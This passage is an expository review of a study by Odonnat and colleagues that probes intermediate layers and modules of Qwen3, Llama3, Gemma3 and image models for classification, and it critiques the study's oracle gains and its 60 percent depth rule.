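The feedforward network produces three of the eight vectors, and each of the other steps produces one. The usual layer output comes from step 6. The vector that was most useful in language models comes from step 4, the second normalisation.

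The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the vectors of each text's tokens, leaving out special markers, and trained a logistic regression on the result. To measure the benefit of a different location, they subtracted the accuracy of the last layer's residual stream from the accuracy of module $m$ at layer $\ell$:

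$$g(\ell, m) = \text{acc}(\ell, m) - \text{acc}(\text{last layer},\, \text{residual stream})$$

The oracle gain is the highest value of $g$ that any tested location reaches:

$$G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,\, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

They also computed the oracle gain from varying only the layer, using the residual stream, and from varying only the module, using the last layer. "Oracle" means that choosing the location requires the test scores, which nobody has in advance for a new task. For a model with 32 layers, the joint oracle gain is the best of 256 results, so it is biased upward, like any best-layer score.

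Odonnat and colleagues therefore also tested fixed locations. The second column of the table shows the average accuracy for the last layer's residual stream, and the other columns show changes from it in percentage points.

| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best layer and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
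| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Moving down to 60 percent depth in the residual stream gained about half a point on average and made the smallest Llama3 model worse. Using the second normalisation at the same depth gained 2.4 points on average, or 86 percent of the oracle gain. With this change, the frozen Gemma3 4B matched GritLM-7B, a larger model built to produce text embeddings. It also saves computation because the layers above don't need to be run.

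Odonnat and colleagues chose both parts of this rule after seeing the results, then evaluated it on the same models and tasks. They chose the second normalisation because it was part of the best combination in eight of the nine models, and 60 percent because it was the average of the best depths. The advantage of the second normalisation over the residual stream is probably real, since it is at least 1.1 points in every model. The depth is less certain, because the best depth was around 70 percent in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in the other two families. Someone who had tested only Llama3 and Gemma3 would have recommended about 50 percent for Qwen3 too. A fair test would choose the rule using two families and evaluate it on the third.

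The rule can fail on a particular task even if it holds on average. It beat the last layer in 78 percent of the 216 combinations of model and task. In BERT-base, it would select layer 7. On the tasks of Liu and colleagues, layer 6 lost far more than layer 8, so a small difference in depth could matter more there than the rule suggests.

Normalising adds no information, so it is not obvious why it helps. It may help by giving tokens roughly equal influence when their vectors are averaged. Without it, a token whose vector is 100 times longer than the others dominates the average, and a probe that receives only the average can't correct for this afterwards. The rescaled vectors may also be easier for logistic regression to learn from, just as standardising helped a trained network on XLNet's last layer.

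But normalising can't be the whole explanation, because the second normalisation worked better at an intermediate layer than at the last one in all nine models. Depth still matters once the vectors have a standard scale. The vector from step 1 would help to separate the two effects, because it is a normalised copy of the previous block's output. Comparing it with that output would measure the benefit of normalising alone, and comparing it with the vector from step 4 would show what the attention step adds.

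### Why the gains are smaller than in the MTEB study

The residual stream's average gain of half a point looks small next to the 2 to 16 percent that Skean and colleagues found. The results differ partly because Skean and colleagues picked the best layer for each model, while Odonnat and colleagues fixed the depth at 60 percent. But even with the best layer for each model, the residual stream captured only 39 percent of the oracle gain on average, or roughly 1.1 points.

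The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. Odonnat and colleagues used only classification, while Skean and colleagues also included clustering and reranking. Clustering and reranking compare vectors directly, so a few dominant dimensions can distort the results, as they did for word similarity in XLNet's last layer. If this also happens in newer models, much of the middle layers' advantage on MTEB comes from how these tasks compare vectors, and the advantage should be smaller for a trained classifier.

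The models also differ, since Skean and colleagues included several small or older ones, such as BERT-base and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the smaller gains in newer models, because the oracle gain grew with size within the Qwen3 and Llama3 families. The amount of pretraining might explain them. Odonnat and colleagues also probed 15 image models, and the families with more pretraining had smaller oracle gains. The best location removed 15.7 percent of the errors in the family with the least pretraining and 7.6 percent in the family with the most. These families also differ in design and training objective, so this is only a hint. Scoring each layer of the same models on both classification and clustering would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

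The 60 percent rule also did not carry over to the image models, where the best location was most often in the last layer, at the output of the feedforward network's nonlinear function. Probing there for every image model and dataset improved accuracy in 64 percent of cases and captured 42 percent of the oracle gain. Some of this advantage may come from size, because the vector at that location is generally longer than the residual stream and gives the probe more inputs. The second normalisation in the language models has no such size advantage, since its vectors are the same length as the residual stream.

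Oracle gains were larger on image datasets where the last layer did badly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly unavoidable, since a dataset with a baseline of 99 percent leaves almost no room for improvement. Comparing the same image model before and after fine-tuning is more informative. When the new images differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before fine-tuning but rose all the way to the last layer afterwards. This supports the view that a last layer does badly when it was trained for something else, and it suggests that a fixed depth that works well for frozen models may be the wrong choice after fine-tuning.
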